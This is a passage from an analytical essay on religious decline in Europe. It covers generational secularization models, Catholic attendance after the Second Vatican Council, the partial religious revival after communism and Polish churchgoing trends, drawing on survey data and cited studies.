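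Irish beliefs changed much less than Irish habits. Between the two surveys Conway compares, belief in God slipped from 95 to 90 percent, belief in hell stayed at about half, and belief in life after death rose from 65 to 75 percent. But far fewer people accepted the Church's claim to be the only source of truth. In the 1970s, 82 percent agreed that it was "the one true church", while in 2008 just 13 percent thought there was truth in only one religion. The questions were worded differently, but hardly enough to explain a difference of 69 points.

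Spain fits the description "without force" least well. Under Francisco Franco, who ruled from 1939 until his death in 1975, the state imposed Catholicism and the Church was one of the regime's main supporters. Sunday practice fell from 68 to 40 percent between 1973 and 1978, according to Clerical Whispers (2025), a blog that summarizes a report by the Spanish demographic observatory CEU-CEFAS (2025). Many who stopped going in those years may have been attending to stay out of trouble. That part of Spain's decline followed the end of coercion, as the religious revivals after communism did, but in Spain the coercion had favored religion.

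But practice fell by another 23 points between 1978 and 2010, when Spain was a democracy. Catholic identity declined later. According to Funcas (2025), a Spanish research foundation, about 90 percent of adults called themselves Catholic in the late 1970s. The share then held at around 80 percent until about 2004 and dropped to about 54 percent by 2023, although Funcas warns that the survey methods changed. Most of this decline therefore came roughly thirty years after Franco's death, too late for the end of his rule to be the direct cause. Practice has meanwhile leveled off. Evangelical Focus' *Only 18% of Spaniards are practising Catholics, finds newest survey* (2026) gives a figure close to Sunday attendance in 2010.

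### Each generation practices less

The British social scientist David Voas compared secularization to the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates. In his secular transition model, countries start at different times, follow a similar path for about 200 years and rarely turn back. In the model, as in Franck and Iannaccone's account of the welfare state, secular institutions take over from churches, and parents become less observant.

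The children lose their parents' example. Anthropologists call costly actions that back up a person's words credibility-enhancing displays. A mother who tells her son that God matters and gets up for church every Sunday is more convincing than one who says the same and stays in bed. The second mother's son grows up with a weaker faith and gives his own children even less to copy. This happens whether or not the parents chose freely, because a mother who stays home for fear of the police sets the same example.

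Stolz and colleagues added that populations lose religious practice first, then the sense that religion is important, and then religious belonging. They tested this order on Pew Research Center surveys from 2008 to 2023 in 111 countries. In each country, they compared the shares of adults under 40 and adults aged 40 and over who attended services weekly, called religion very important and identified with a religion. They then ranked the countries by a secularity score that combined the three measures. If practice declines first, the generations should differ mainly in attendance in the most religious countries and mainly in belonging in the least religious ones.

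Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* compares older and younger adults in Senegal, the United States and Denmark. In Senegal, 78 percent of older adults attend services weekly, and the share is 14 points lower among younger adults, but almost everyone of any age identifies as Muslim and finds religion very important. Younger Americans are less likely than older ones to attend services, to find religion very important and to identify with a religion. In Denmark, few people of any age attend, and the main difference is that 79 percent of older adults identify with a religion, while the share is 26 points lower among younger adults.

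The statistical model behind the study gives each measure an S-shaped curve:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − b)))

Here s is the country's secularity score, a is how steeply the measure falls, and b is the midpoint, the score at which half the population still meets the measure. Among younger adults, the midpoint was 0.38 units higher for importance than for attendance, and 1.35 units higher for belonging than for attendance.

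If a is 2 for both attendance and belonging, a distance of 1.35 means that 94 percent of the population still belong when half attend, and that attendance has fallen to 6 percent by the time only half belong. If younger people's attendance curve also runs 0.2 units ahead of older people's, the generations differ by 10 points when half of the older group attends, but by only 2 points when 6 percent of it does. A small age gap can therefore mean either that a decline hasn't started or that it is nearly over.

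Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Where 5 percent of older people attend services, attendance among younger people can't be 14 points lower, so any age gap has to appear in another measure. But arithmetic doesn't explain why attendance gets close to zero first, while belonging stays high. The same order appeared in a second set of surveys, covering 58 countries.

The greater difficulty is that the main test compares countries at roughly one time. It treats Senegal today as being early on a path that Denmark has nearly finished, but Senegal may never follow that path. Stolz and colleagues also looked at 17 countries with at least five rounds of surveys between 1981 and 2022. The order was the same overall, but the fit was poor for some countries, and South Africa became more religious on every measure. Their estimate that a full transition takes about 250 years relies on at most 40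 years of data per country and assumes a constant pace. They call this limited time span arguably the study's most important weakness and say the assumption could be wrong. The Orthodox and Muslim countries of the former communist bloc do not fit the sequence at all.

Age gaps also don't show whether today's young people will become more religious as they get older. In Spain, people have become less religious with age. Funcas' *Notas de Coyuntura Social* (2025) reports that 83 percent of people born between 1943 and 1952 called themselves Catholic in 2002, compared with 73 percent in 2024. Among those born between 1973 and 1984, the share fell from 60 to 42 percent. Funcas attributes most of the national decline to cohort replacement, but the drop within each of these cohorts came from adults leaving the Church.

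The generational account explains Ireland less well. According to Breen and Macmillan's *Saints, scholars, sceptics and secularists*, between 88 and 96 percent of every age group attended Mass weekly in 1981. By 2018 the rate was 12.5 percent in the youngest group and 64 percent in the oldest. The oldest group in 2018 were already adults in 1981, so if they had kept their habits, as the generational account assumes most adults do, close to 90 percent would still have attended weekly. Instead, about a quarter of them had given up weekly Mass in middle or old age.

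France fits the model better, despite its strict official secularism, which some scholars think governments and activists have interpreted in an increasingly antireligious way since the 1960s. In *Is France exceptionally irreligious?*, Stolz, Biolcati and Molteni (2021) compared France with other Catholic countries in Western Europe, using 1,665 surveys of nearly 1.8 million people across the continent. France was less religious than the others, but the gap had narrowed in recent decades, and they found nothing peculiar to France in the previous forty years that could explain it. They attribute the gap to a French decline that started earlier or from a lower level. If so, recent government policy had little to do with the gap, which supports calling the French decline voluntary.

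### Catholic attendance after the Second Vatican Council

After the 1960s, Catholic attendance fell faster than Protestant attendance. A general decline in religiosity from each generation to the next doesn't explain this difference. Barro and colleagues tested whether the Second Vatican Council caused it, using an event study, which checks whether places exposed to an event begin to diverge from other places when it happens.

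The economists classed a country as Catholic if at least half its population was Catholic in 1900, long before the council could have influenced anyone's affiliation. They used 1955–64, the last decade before the council ended, as the baseline. For each of the other decades, they estimated how the gap in monthly attendance between Catholic and other countries differed from the baseline gap. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and changes common to all of them, as well as for population, schooling, infant mortality, economic growth and communist rule.

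The economists found that attendance fell about 4 percentage points more in Catholic countries than elsewhere in each decade between 1965 and 2015. For example, if attendance fell from 60 to 52 percent in Catholic countries and from 40 to 36 percent elsewhere, the relative decline would be 4 points, because other countries lost 4 of the 8 points without the council. In Harvard Gazette, Barro puts the total relative decline by 2010 at "something like 20 percentage points".

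The economists compared Catholic countries first with all other countries, in a sample of 67 (East and West Germany counted separately), and then with only Protestant and Orthodox countries, in a sample of 41. The relative decline was similar both times. It was also similar for children's attendance, and when the economists used each country's exact Catholic share instead of the 50 percent cutoff. Before the council, trends in Catholic and other countries did not differ significantly. An earlier divergence would have pointed to a cause older than the council, but many countries have no data from before 1945, so the test could have missed a small one.

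Pope John XXIII was elderly when he called the Second Vatican Council, and most observers expected him to leave the Church much as it was. People therefore had little reason to change their behavior before the reforms. Priests then began to say Mass in local languages while facing the congregation, the Church recognized Protestant denominations as churches, and Catholics no longer had to eat fish on Fridays.

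The economists argue that making a religion easier can empty its churches because worship is a club good, meaning that what each member gets out of it depends on how committed the other members are. A service is more rewarding in a full church where people sing than in a half-empty one where they look at their watches. Strict rules keep out people who would contribute little, because they don't find membership worth the trouble. When a church relaxes its rules, half-hearted members can stay with little effort, services become less rewarding, and some committed members lose interest.

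This explanation works less well outside small groups whose rules set them apart. In Ireland or Spain in 1960 nearly everyone was Catholic, so eating fish on Friday hardly separated the devout from the lukewarm. The high attendance of Dutch Protestants seems to support the club account, but it could also be high because Protestants who stop going tend to stop calling themselves Protestant, while lapsed Catholics still call themselves Catholic.

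Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, thought the dispute over birth control did the damage. The council raised the subject, a papal commission recommended a more liberal position, and Pope Paul VI rejected it in 1968. Greeley thought this destroyed the Church's authority. He and Michael Hout found that weekly attendance among American Catholics fell from 68 percent in 1966 to 52 percent in 1978 and then stayed level until at least 1984. A single blow to authority fits that timing better than it fits the international result, in which the relative decline continued for five decades. Children of parents who had stopped attending could have prolonged the decline, as could the later sexual abuse scandals, which *Harvard Gazette* says probably contributed.

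A third possibility is that the Church lost the people who did its work. Barro and colleagues cite research finding that the number of nuns in the United States fell by more than 30 percent between 1966 and 1980, and Catholic schools then began to close.

The event study shows when Catholic countries diverged but not why, so it doesn't establish any of these mechanisms. Barro told Catholic News Agency (2025) that the study could not rule out something else happening at the same time. One possible factor is the end of Spain's dictatorship ten years after the council, since practice fell by 28 points around that date. Another is that Scandinavian attendance had little room to fall after the 1970s, so attendance in Catholic countries could have fallen relative to Scandinavia without declining any faster than before. This can't be the whole explanation, because the result also holds when Catholic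 countries are compared with all other countries, many of which had high and stable attendance.

Ireland is the hardest case to explain if the reforms of the Second Vatican Council themselves caused the decline. Neither Ireland nor the rest of Canada had a collapse like Quebec's after the council, and 91 percent of people in Ireland still attended Mass weekly eight years after it closed. The council may have made Catholic practice easier to abandon, but local factors seem to have determined when people abandoned it.

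### Security, schooling and women's lives

The council can't explain why Protestant countries secularized too, and often earlier. A more general explanation has to account for both that and the slow change between generations. In their study of France, Stolz and colleagues conclude from earlier research that education, welfare, religious diversity and secular competition all work almost entirely by making parents less likely to pass on a religion. This would explain why the causes are so hard to tell apart, since each would change adults little and leave their children less religious.

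Dutch people with more schooling tend to be less religious. In 2017, 64 percent of people with only primary education belonged to a religion and 20 percent attended services monthly, compared with 37 and 12 percent of people with higher education. Part of this gap reflects age, because older Dutch people are more religious and tend to have less schooling. Schooling also can't explain why older Irish people stopped going to Mass decades after they had left school. Conway suggests that the abuse scandals and Sunday shopping led people to stop attending, and both could have affected adults of any age. Breen and Macmillan think that the scandals sped up the Irish decline but did not cause it.

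Changes in women's lives could have mattered a great deal if mothers did more than fathers to bring children up in a religion. In Barro and colleagues' data, mothers attended services more than fathers, by an average of 7 points across all countries and 14 points in the United States, so a mother who stopped going might have weakened religion at home more than a father who did. In the Netherlands, women may have moved away from religion faster than men. Among people aged 75 and over, 64 percent of women and 54 percent of men claim a religion, a gap of 10 points, compared with 5 points among all adults. This fits the idea that women's work and independence weakened religion at home, but it doesn't test it. Younger men have become less religious too, and the figures don't show which parent's example mattered more.

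The explanation based on welfare and security has broader support. Voas and Doebler, in *Secularization in Europe*, review studies which found that people practice religion less in countries with stronger welfare systems, and that religious commitment is greatest where life is least secure. This could explain both Protestant and Catholic decline. It is also easier to test than the other explanations, because wars and economic crises reduce security. If insecurity makes people more religious, attendance should rise during these crises.

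Religious attendance rises after wars and depressions, but very little. Using data since 1920, Barro and colleagues estimated that a major war raises monthly attendance by 1.1 percentage points within ten years and a typical depression by 0.5 points. Attendance in the Global North has fallen by 27 points since 1945. A few bad years may be too few to reverse the effects of decades of security, especially among adults who never learned to practice as children. Voas and Doebler think religion may have declined partly because parents gave their children more control over their own lives, but that researchers still don't know which changes in young people's lives mattered most.

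## How much religion came back after communist rule ended?

Wars and depressions have changed attendance by only about a percentage point, but Western governments had not been suppressing it. Communist governments in Europe had, and nearly all of them stopped between 1989 and 1991. Sociologists have disagreed ever since about how much religion returned. Voas and Doebler recount that Andrew Greeley and others saw a broad revival, while other scholars saw a short surge, a revival only in Orthodox countries, or none. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because belonging and belief rose far more than attendance.

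### Belonging and belief

*Secularization, Individualization, or (Re)vitalization?* (Müller 2011) compared surveys from around 1990 and around 2008 in 18 formerly communist countries. The averages below group the countries by main religious tradition and weight each country equally.

| Main tradition | Belong to a denomination | Believe in God | Attend monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox (6 countries) | 66 to 83% | 62 to 84% | 17 to 26% |
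| Catholic (7) | 72 to 73% | 65 to 70% | 37 to 34% |
| Protestant (3) | 28 to 36% | 49 to 45% | 8 to 9% |
| Muslim (2) | 85 to 74% | 86 to 92% | 41 to 30% |

Across all 18 countries, the share of people who belonged to a denomination rose by an average of 7 percentage points and the share who believed in God by 10, while monthly attendance rose by less than half a point. Russia and Bulgaria changed most. In Russia, belonging rose from 34 to 64 percent and belief from 35 to 71 percent, but monthly attendance rose only from 6 to 15 percent. In Bulgaria, belonging rose from 33 to 74 percent and attendance from 9 to 16 percent. In the Czech Republic, belonging fell from 41 to 30 percent.

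The starting figures are the weak part of this comparison. For Serbia, Moldova, Ukraine, Bosnia and Albania they date from the mid-1990s, so they miss the first years after communist rule. Many of the others come from the 1990 round of the European Values Study, a large survey repeated about once a decade, and that round may have understated religiosity. Voas and Doebler noticed that religiosity also seemed to jump between 1990 and 1999 in the Nordic countries and Portugal, where they knew of no other evidence for a revival. Among Portuguese born in the 1960s, the share calling religion important supposedly rose from 38 to 83 percent. The same error could account for part of the eastern rise. Attendance did not jump in the Nordic countries, though, so the attendance figures are probably more reliable than the others.

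A later survey confirms that religious belonging rose a great deal, at least in Russia. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* reports interviews from 2015 and 2016 in 18 countries. The list overlaps with Müller's but also includes Greece, which was never communist. Only 15 percent of Russians said they had no religion, down from a majority in the last years of the Soviet Union.

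Many adults in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus said they had grown up without a religion and were now Orthodox. Far fewer said they had been raised Orthodox and now had no religion. In Russia, 22 percent reported an upbringing without religion, so at least 7 percent of adults must have acquired one since. That is surprisingly few if most Russians had no religion around 1990. Some of the others had probably grown up in believing families, denied having a religion while the Soviet state penalized it, and later acknowledged it again. Others may have revised their memories, like the adults Hayward and colleagues studied. A Russian who became Orthodox in 1992 might sincerely recall an Orthodox childhood. The number who remember growing up without religion therefore probably understates how many people changed what they called themselves.

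Pew Research Center asked these new Orthodox Christians in Russia and Ukraine why they had become Orthodox. The most common reason was that religion had become more acceptable in society, which 53 percent gave in Russia and 69 percent in Ukraine. Nearly half in each country wanted a stronger connection to their national heritage. In Ukraine, 60 percent also cited marriage to an Orthodox Christian, twice the Russian share. Greater acceptance lets people admit to a faith they had been hiding, but it may also lead people with little faith to call themselves religious. The survey answers don't show how many people were in each group.

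Religion also became more important to people in the former Soviet republics, but not to a high level. In Russia, 57 percent called religion at least somewhat important in their lives, while 44 percent said it had been for their families when they were children. Only 15 percent called it very important in their own lives. In all four of the mainly Catholic countries in the survey (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania and Poland), people rated religion as less important to them than it had been in their childhood homes. This was true in Lithuania even though, by Müller's figures, religious belonging there had risen by 23 points.

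The rise in belief also looks smaller when researchers ask more exact questions. Müller's figures come from a yes-or-no question about God, and he points out that people who answer it are partly declaring which group they belong to. Even in the region's more religious countries, apart from Poland, only a minority of believers held the traditional Christian idea of a personal God. In Russia in 2000, 49 percent believed at least somewhat in faith healers and 47 percent in astrology.

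Meulemann (2004), in *Enforced Secularization*, used a question that let people express doubt or indifference as well as belief and disbelief. He counted people as believers if they had no doubt that God exists or if they believed in some higher power. To separate the effect of force from ordinary secularization, he compared Slovenia, Hungary, Russia and East Germany with Western countries that had similar levels of religious practice, and attributed any lower belief in the former communist countries to communist rule. He treated Poland separately because belief there was higher than in any of the Western countries.

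In 1991, the odds that someone believed were about 60 percent lower in Russia, Slovenia, Hungary and East Germany than in comparable Western countries. By 1998 the gap had narrowed by roughly a quarter, a change small enough to be due to chance. If half the people in a Western country believed, the model implies that 29 percent did in its eastern counterpart in 1991 and 33 percent in 1998. Belief rose by 7 or 8 percentage points in Russia and Slovenia but did not rise in Hungary or East Germany. Among Russians who were not believers, flat denial of God also became more common.

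Seven years is a short time, and Russia was the only Orthodox country in the group, so the result is limited evidence about Orthodox Europe as a whole. But it suggests that much of the loss of belief under communism was real, because a large gap remained in 1998, when people no longer had a reason to hide their faith.

### Attendance before and after 1990

Barro and colleagues tested whether people returned to religious services after communist rule ended, using the same kind of event study they had applied to the Second Vatican Council. Their recall data cover 16 formerly communist countries: Russia and five other former Soviet republics, Croatia and Slovenia, six countries of the former Soviet bloc (counting East Germany), Mongolia and Cambodia. They compared attendance in these countries with attendance in 51 others over five-year periods, with 1988–92 as the baseline. If people did return,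 attendance in the formerly communist countries should have risen relative to the others after 1992 and stayed higher.

Adults' relative attendance rose by perhaps 3 points by 2000 and was back at its baseline by 2005. The results were similar when weekly attendance was used and when only European countries were compared. The temporary rise need not mean that anyone went back to church, because relative attendance also rises when attendance falls in the comparison countries.

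Children's attendance recovered somewhat more. The estimates are positive in every period from 1995 to 2010, and the one for 2000, about 7 points, is too large to attribute to chance. The economists think this may be because schools brought back religious teaching and practices. If so, the children were attending because their schools took them, and the figures for adults suggest that few parents started going too.

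The average also combines Orthodox countries, where attendance rose by about 10 points after 1990 and seems to have stayed up until 2010, with Catholic and Protestant countries, where it did not rise. The economists relate this difference to earlier work by Ksenia Northmore-Ball and Geoffrey Evans, who argued that Orthodox and Catholic churches had very different relationships with the communist state and so had different prospects of revival.

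The 10-point Orthodox gain is also relative to other countries, and attendance itself rose less. Between 1990 and 2010, monthly attendance rose from 4 to 6 percent in Russia, from 9 to 12 percent in Bulgaria, from 23 to 24 percent in Ukraine and from 22 to 34 percent in Georgia. The average rise was 4.5 points, and Georgia accounts for two thirds of it. Much of the rest of the 10 points presumably comes from falling attendance in the comparison countries.

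### Could the study have missed a revival?

The event study may understate the revival because its baseline period, 1988–92, includes the end of communist rule and perhaps the start of the revival itself. Voas and Doebler cite Froese's finding that monthly attendance grew dramatically around 1990 and then leveled off. If attendance in some country was 10 percent in 1985, averaged 14 percent over 1988–92 and reached 17 percent in 2000, the event study would record a rise of 3 points instead of the full 7. Recalled dates are also imprecise. Someone describing life at "around 11 or 12" may be thinking of a year or two later, which would spread a sudden jump over neighboring periods.

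In Russia, however, recalled attendance was only 4 percent in 1990, after falling for decades, so any revival included in the baseline there must be tiny. Surveys of current attendance can't show whether the other countries' baselines include some revival, because most of these surveys start in 1990 or later and could have missed the same early growth.

The data are also sparser after 2000. Someone who was 12 in 2000 was old enough to answer both the 2008 and 2018 surveys, but someone who was 12 in 2005 was usually old enough only for the 2018 survey. The fall in adult attendance after 2000 therefore appears just as the number of surveys drops from two to one. For Poland, Latvia, Ukraine and East Germany, the economists had no usable recollections of adult attendance in 2010, so they used figures from surveys of current attendance instead.

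For nine of the other countries, Müller's surveys provide a check on the recollections. All the figures are for monthly attendance.

| Country | Recalled, 1990 | Recalled, 2010 | Surveyed, about 1990 | Surveyed, about 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4% | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| Bulgaria | 9% | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| Estonia | 3% | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Croatia | 43% | 47% | 41% | 43% |
| Hungary | 18% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
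| Czech Republic | 11% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| Slovenia | 43% | 42% | 35% | 25% |
| Lithuania | 36% | 22% | 27% | 29% |
| Slovakia | 46% | 27% | 41% | 40% |

The two sources disagree sharply about some countries. Depending on the source, attendance in Slovakia either collapsed or hardly changed, and Estonia had either a strong revival or none. The trend in any single country is therefore too uncertain to base an argument on. But across the nine countries, attendance fell by an average of 2 points in the recollections, and the average change in the surveys was almost exactly zero, so neither source supports a general return to church. Müller also found that attendance rose by an average of 8.5 points in his six Orthodox countries, which supports the event study's main exception. Attendance rose most in Romania, which the event study doesn't cover, going from 31 to 50 percent.

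The average change was about zero, but by the economists' figures attendance rose in nine of the 16 countries between 1990 and 2010, fell in six and stayed level in Hungary. Attendance fell 17 points in Poland and 14 in Cambodia, and rose 8 in Mongolia. Communism ended in all of these countries, so something else must explain why attendance rose in some and fell in others.

Most of the studies that found a revival measured something other than monthly attendance. Greeley compared beliefs in 1991 and 1998. Evans and Northmore-Ball studied Russia, where belonging, belief and attendance all rose. The Hungarian sociologist Miklós Tomka argued that more young people in the region had discovered God than had lost their faith. He also thought churchgoing matters less in Orthodox Christianity than in the western churches, so low attendance need not mean weak religion. This is a fair objection to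 a monthly threshold. If many Russians began going to church at Easter and a few other festivals, belonging would rise and monthly attendance would not. But such a revival would still be much less demanding than the practice that communist governments had suppressed.

### Older and younger generations

A real religious revival should have been strongest among people who grew up after the repression eased. Molteni, in *Religious Change among Cohorts in Eastern Europe*, looked for this pattern in 12 formerly communist countries, using European Values Study interviews from 1990 to 2010 with 39,257 people born after 1930. Molteni converted each person's answer about attendance into a chance of being in church in a given week, which was 0.99 for someone who went weekly, 0.23 for monthly and 0.02 for once a year. The average was 0.19, meaning about a fifth of these people would have attended a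 service in a typical week. People counted as believers only if they believed in God, heaven and hell.

Molteni then estimated how much practice and belief changed with each later birth year, allowing the trend to bend at points that roughly match the stages of communist rule.

| Year of birth | Practice, change per birth year | Belief, change per birth year |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–55 | −0.5 points | −0.4 points |
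| 1956–70 | −0.1 points | +0.3 points |
| 1971–85 | −0.2 points | +0.6 points |
| 1986–90 | no change | −2.1 points |

Together, these changes lower practice from about 30 percent among people born in 1930 to about 13 percent among those born in 1985. Belief falls from about 42 percent among those born in 1930 to 32 percent among those born in 1955, rises to about 46 percent among those born in 1985, and then drops by about 10 points over the next five birth years. Greeley had described a U-shaped curve, with grandchildren closer to their grandparents' faith than their parents were. Molteni's results partly support this pattern for belief, but practice rises again in only a few countries.

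Molteni suggests that many people who grew up in the later, milder decades of communism professed belief partly to distance themselves from the regime, and that people who came of age after 1989 no longer needed to. Some of the apparent rise from one generation to the next may have a simpler explanation, which is that religiosity rose over time for everyone. People born in 1980 could be interviewed only in 1999 or later, when religiosity was generally higher, whereas people born in 1950 could also be interviewed in 1990. The drop among people born after 1985 is also uncertain, because it depends on the youngest people in a single survey round.

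Voas and Doebler separated change within generations from differences between them, and found both in Central and Eastern Europe. People interviewed in later rounds were generally more religious than people of the same generation interviewed earlier, but within each round the young were usually less religious than the old. The average can therefore fall even if a revival lasts. Suppose a country has three generations of equal size, and 40 percent of the oldest are religious, 30 percent of the middle one and 20 percent of the youngest, an average of 30 percent. A revival adds 5 percentage points to each generation and lifts the average to 35 percent. Then the oldest generation dies, the other two stay as religious as they were, and a new generation grows up in which 15 percent are religious. The average falls to 25 percent, below where it started.

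Voas and Doebler expect something like this in the East unless young people change, which may be happening in Orthodox countries. Molteni found no clear fall in belief there, and a rise in religious practice of 0.9 points per birth year among people born from 1986 to 1990. The rise started from a very low level and was mainly due to Russia and Bulgaria.

### Why Orthodox countries don't follow the usual sequence

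Stolz and colleagues found that in most of the world religious practice declines first and belonging last. This sequence does not hold in what they call the eastern post-communist countries, which have Orthodox or Muslim majorities and include Russia, Serbia, Georgia and Tajikistan. Belonging has risen in Russia, although so few people attend services that, under the sequence, the young should be dropping the religious label, as they are in Denmark. Across the eastern post-communist countries, the generations differ little on any of the three measures, and on some the young are more religious than the old. Formerly communist countries with a Catholic or Protestant tradition, such as Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, fit the sequence fairly well.

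Stolz and colleagues propose that communist governments first pushed religion below its natural level and a nationalist religious revival then raised it again. Both would shrink the gap between generations. Older people had grown up under official atheism, so they were less religious than older people elsewhere, and younger people had grown up while the national church was regaining its prestige. Catholic and Protestant countries went through the suppression but, on this account, had no comparable revival.

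Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. They gave the eastern countries a separate adjustment in their main model and left Russia out of their test of change over time, so the model accommodates the exception but did not predict it. The explanation is plausible and fits well with the reasons people gave for becoming Orthodox. But several other explanations could also fit countries that share a religious tradition, a region and a history of economic hardship. Müller, for instance, noted that religion grew most where the years after communism brought poverty, instability or war, and least where the transition went well.

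The idea that effort matters does hold up in the East. Religious belonging and a general belief in God take little effort, and they came back much more than attendance did.

Stolz and colleagues also describe the revival as transitory. Coutinho, Burkimsher and Clements, in *Secularization or Revival; Polarization or Convergence?*, found that among young adults it had continued in some Orthodox countries and faded in other formerly communist ones. They compared adults aged 18 to 35 across three rounds of the European Values Study, from 1999 to 2017–21, scoring each person from 0 to 60 on attendance, prayer, belief in God and how much God and religion mattered to them. They left out belonging because its meaning varies so much between countries. In the latest round, young people in Orthodox countries were the most religious in the study.

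The revival was still going on among the young almost thirty years after communism ended, which is a long time for a temporary revival. But Stolz and colleagues estimate that the whole decline of religion takes 250 years, so they could still be right that the revival is temporary. Most of the latest interviews also took place in 2017 and 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put the region's two largest Orthodox populations at war with each other. The war could change what a religious label means to people who hold it partly as a sign of nationality.

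### What "partial recovery" means

All of these comparisons start around 1990, when religion was already at a low point, so a rise since then could still leave most of the earlier loss in place. The economists' recollection data go back further. Across their 16 countries, monthly attendance averaged about 48 percent at the earliest available date near the start of communist rule, 25 percent in 1990 and 23 percent in 2010. In Hungary it fell from 69 to 18 percent and stayed there. In Russia it fell 23 percentage points between 1930 and 1990 and regained 2 by 2010. Only Georgia, Estonia and Mongolia ended above their earliest figures, which date from 1945, 1950 and 1955 respectively. By then, communists had governed Georgia and Mongolia for decades and Estonia for most of the previous ten years, so attendance may already have fallen a long way.

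No comparable early figures exist for belief. The nearest comes from the suppressed Soviet census of 1937, which recorded 56 percent of people as believers. In 2008, 71 percent of Russians said they believed in God. The questions were different and the census covered the whole Soviet Union, but stated belief in Russia may well have returned to at least its 1937 level.

The recovery was partial, and its form differed between countries. In the Orthodox countries, belonging and stated belief in God rebounded strongly, but attendance rose less and stayed low except in Georgia and Romania. In most Catholic and Protestant countries, attendance did not recover at all, while belonging and belief rose in some places and fell in others.

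## What happened where one nation met both kinds of change?

Quebec and Russia differed in much more than whether the state used force. Quebec was richer and Catholic, while Russia was mainly Orthodox, and in the earliest figures Russians already attended services far less often than Quebecers. Any of these differences could explain why some religion returned in Russia and little in Quebec. A comparison within one nation removes many of them, because the groups being compared share a language, a history and often a church.

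Czechs and Slovaks lived under the same communist government for forty years, but religious affiliation fell much further among Czechs. *Modifications in the Religious Field of Central and Eastern Europe* (Pollack, 2001) reports that between 1951 and 1991 the share of people without a religion rose from 9 to 40 percent among Czechs and from 1 to 10 percent among Slovaks. Pollack thinks many Czechs regarded Catholicism as a religion prescribed from above because Prague had been closely tied to the rulers in Vienna, while in Slovakia the Church could speak for the nation. Since the two peoples differed this much under one government, we can't safely attribute the difference between Quebec and Russia to force alone.

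In Ukraine, the amount of force used against religion varied by region. Western Ukraine was under Polish rule until the Second World War, so it missed the first two decades of Soviet campaigns against religion. In the late 1990s, the share of people who called themselves religious was at least three times as high there as in the east. Longer and harsher repression seems to have weakened religion more, although western Ukraine also had a different church history.

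Poland and Germany allow a comparison between religious decline under force and decline without it. Poles lived through one after the other, while Germans lived through both at the same time, on opposite sides of the border between East and West.

### Polish churchgoing before and after 1989

The communist state reduced Polish churchgoing very little. In the recollections gathered by Barro and colleagues, 97 percent of Polish adults attended services monthly in 1930, and 85 percent still did in 2000. According to Pollack, the Polish government was less repressive than those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It also failed to collectivize farming, so the villages that supported parish life survived. Catholicism had set Poles apart from Protestant Prussia and Orthodox Russia for centuries, and the Church had gained standing from its part in the resistance to the Nazis. Coercion failed in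 Poland partly because the Church was strong and partly because the state used less force than East Germany or Czechoslovakia did.

The Polish Church's own counts are more detailed. On one Sunday each year, every parish records how many people come to Mass. ISKK, the Church's statistical institute, then calculates attendance as a share of the Catholics required to attend, leaving out young children and people too ill or frail to go. The figures below come from ISKK's *Annuarium Statisticum Ecclesiae in Polonia 2024* (2025) for years up to 2024, and from DEON.pl's *ISKK opublikował najnowsze dane. Tak zmieniły się praktyki religijne Polaków* (2026) for 2025.

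| Year | At Sunday Mass | Taking communion |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 51.0% | 7.8% |
| 1982 | 57.0% | 9.6% |
| 1987 | 53.3% | 11.1% |
| 1989 | 46.7% | 9.9% |
| 1990 | 50.3% | 10.7% |
| 2003 | 46.0% | 16.9% |
| 2019 | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| 2021 | 28.3% | 12.9% |
| 2025 | 30.2% | 14.9% |

Religious attendance in Poland fell by less than 0.1 percentage points a year between 1980 and 1990, and by nearly 0.6 points a year between 1990 and 2025. But this comparison depends heavily on the years chosen. Attendance peaked in 1982, when the country was under martial law and the government was suppressing the Solidarity trade union. From that peak to 1989, it fell by 1.5 points a year, faster than it has since.

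The recollections depend less on single years. Even if the whole fall from 97 to 85 percent took place during the 45 or so years of communist rule, the decline was less than 0.3 percentage points a year, about half the rate since 1990. The comparison is rough, because someone who cuts back from weekly to monthly Mass lowers the parish count without lowering the monthly attendance rate. Still, the evidence overall suggests that Polish churchgoing has declined faster since 1990 than it did under communism.

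The faster decline, however, began years after the pressure ended. Attendance was almost the same in 2003 as in 1991, then fell by 9 points over the next 16 years. It fell by almost as much again between 2019 and 2021, when the government limited church capacity during the pandemic, and had regained only about 2 points by 2025.

That last drop is hard to classify as chosen or forced. The limits kept people away for reasons unrelated to atheism, and people stayed away by choice once the limits ended. A short interruption can evidently have a long effect if many churchgoers attended mostly out of habit.

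### Young and old in Poland

Polls give higher attendance rates than the parish counts, as they did in Quebec, but they can show attendance by age group. According to *Religiousness of Poles*, by the Polish state research agency CBOS, the share of adults who attended at least weekly fell from 69.5 percent in March 1992 to 43 percent in August 2021. CNE.news' *Unbelief is growing among the Poles* reports that the share among people aged 18 to 24 fell from 69 to 23 percent over the same period.

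The young people of 1992 had spent most or all of their school years under communism, yet they attended Mass as often as everyone else. The young people of 2021, born between 1996 and 2003, grew up in a democracy whose schools offered religion classes, but they attended only about half as often as adults in general. According to TVP Info's report on the 111-country study by Stolz and colleagues, the gap in religiosity between younger and older people is larger in Poland than in any other country studied.

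Many Poles have stopped practicing religion within their own lifetimes. In a 2022 CBOS survey, 19 percent of adults said they did not practice at all, and Notes from Poland reports that 85 percent of this group had practiced earlier in life. The youngest adults were about three times as likely as the oldest to say they never practiced. This resembles the first stage of Quebec's decline, except that in Poland the young are leaving fastest.

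Catholic identity in Poland has hardly changed. When Pew Research Center surveyed the country in 2015–16, 94 percent of adults said they had grown up Catholic and 87 percent still called themselves Catholic. In CBOS's *Religijność Polaków w ostatnich dziesięcioleciach* (2024), 89 percent of adults identified as Catholic, although only 39 percent attended religious services at least weekly. The share of adults who called themselves nonbelievers rose from 8 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in 2024.

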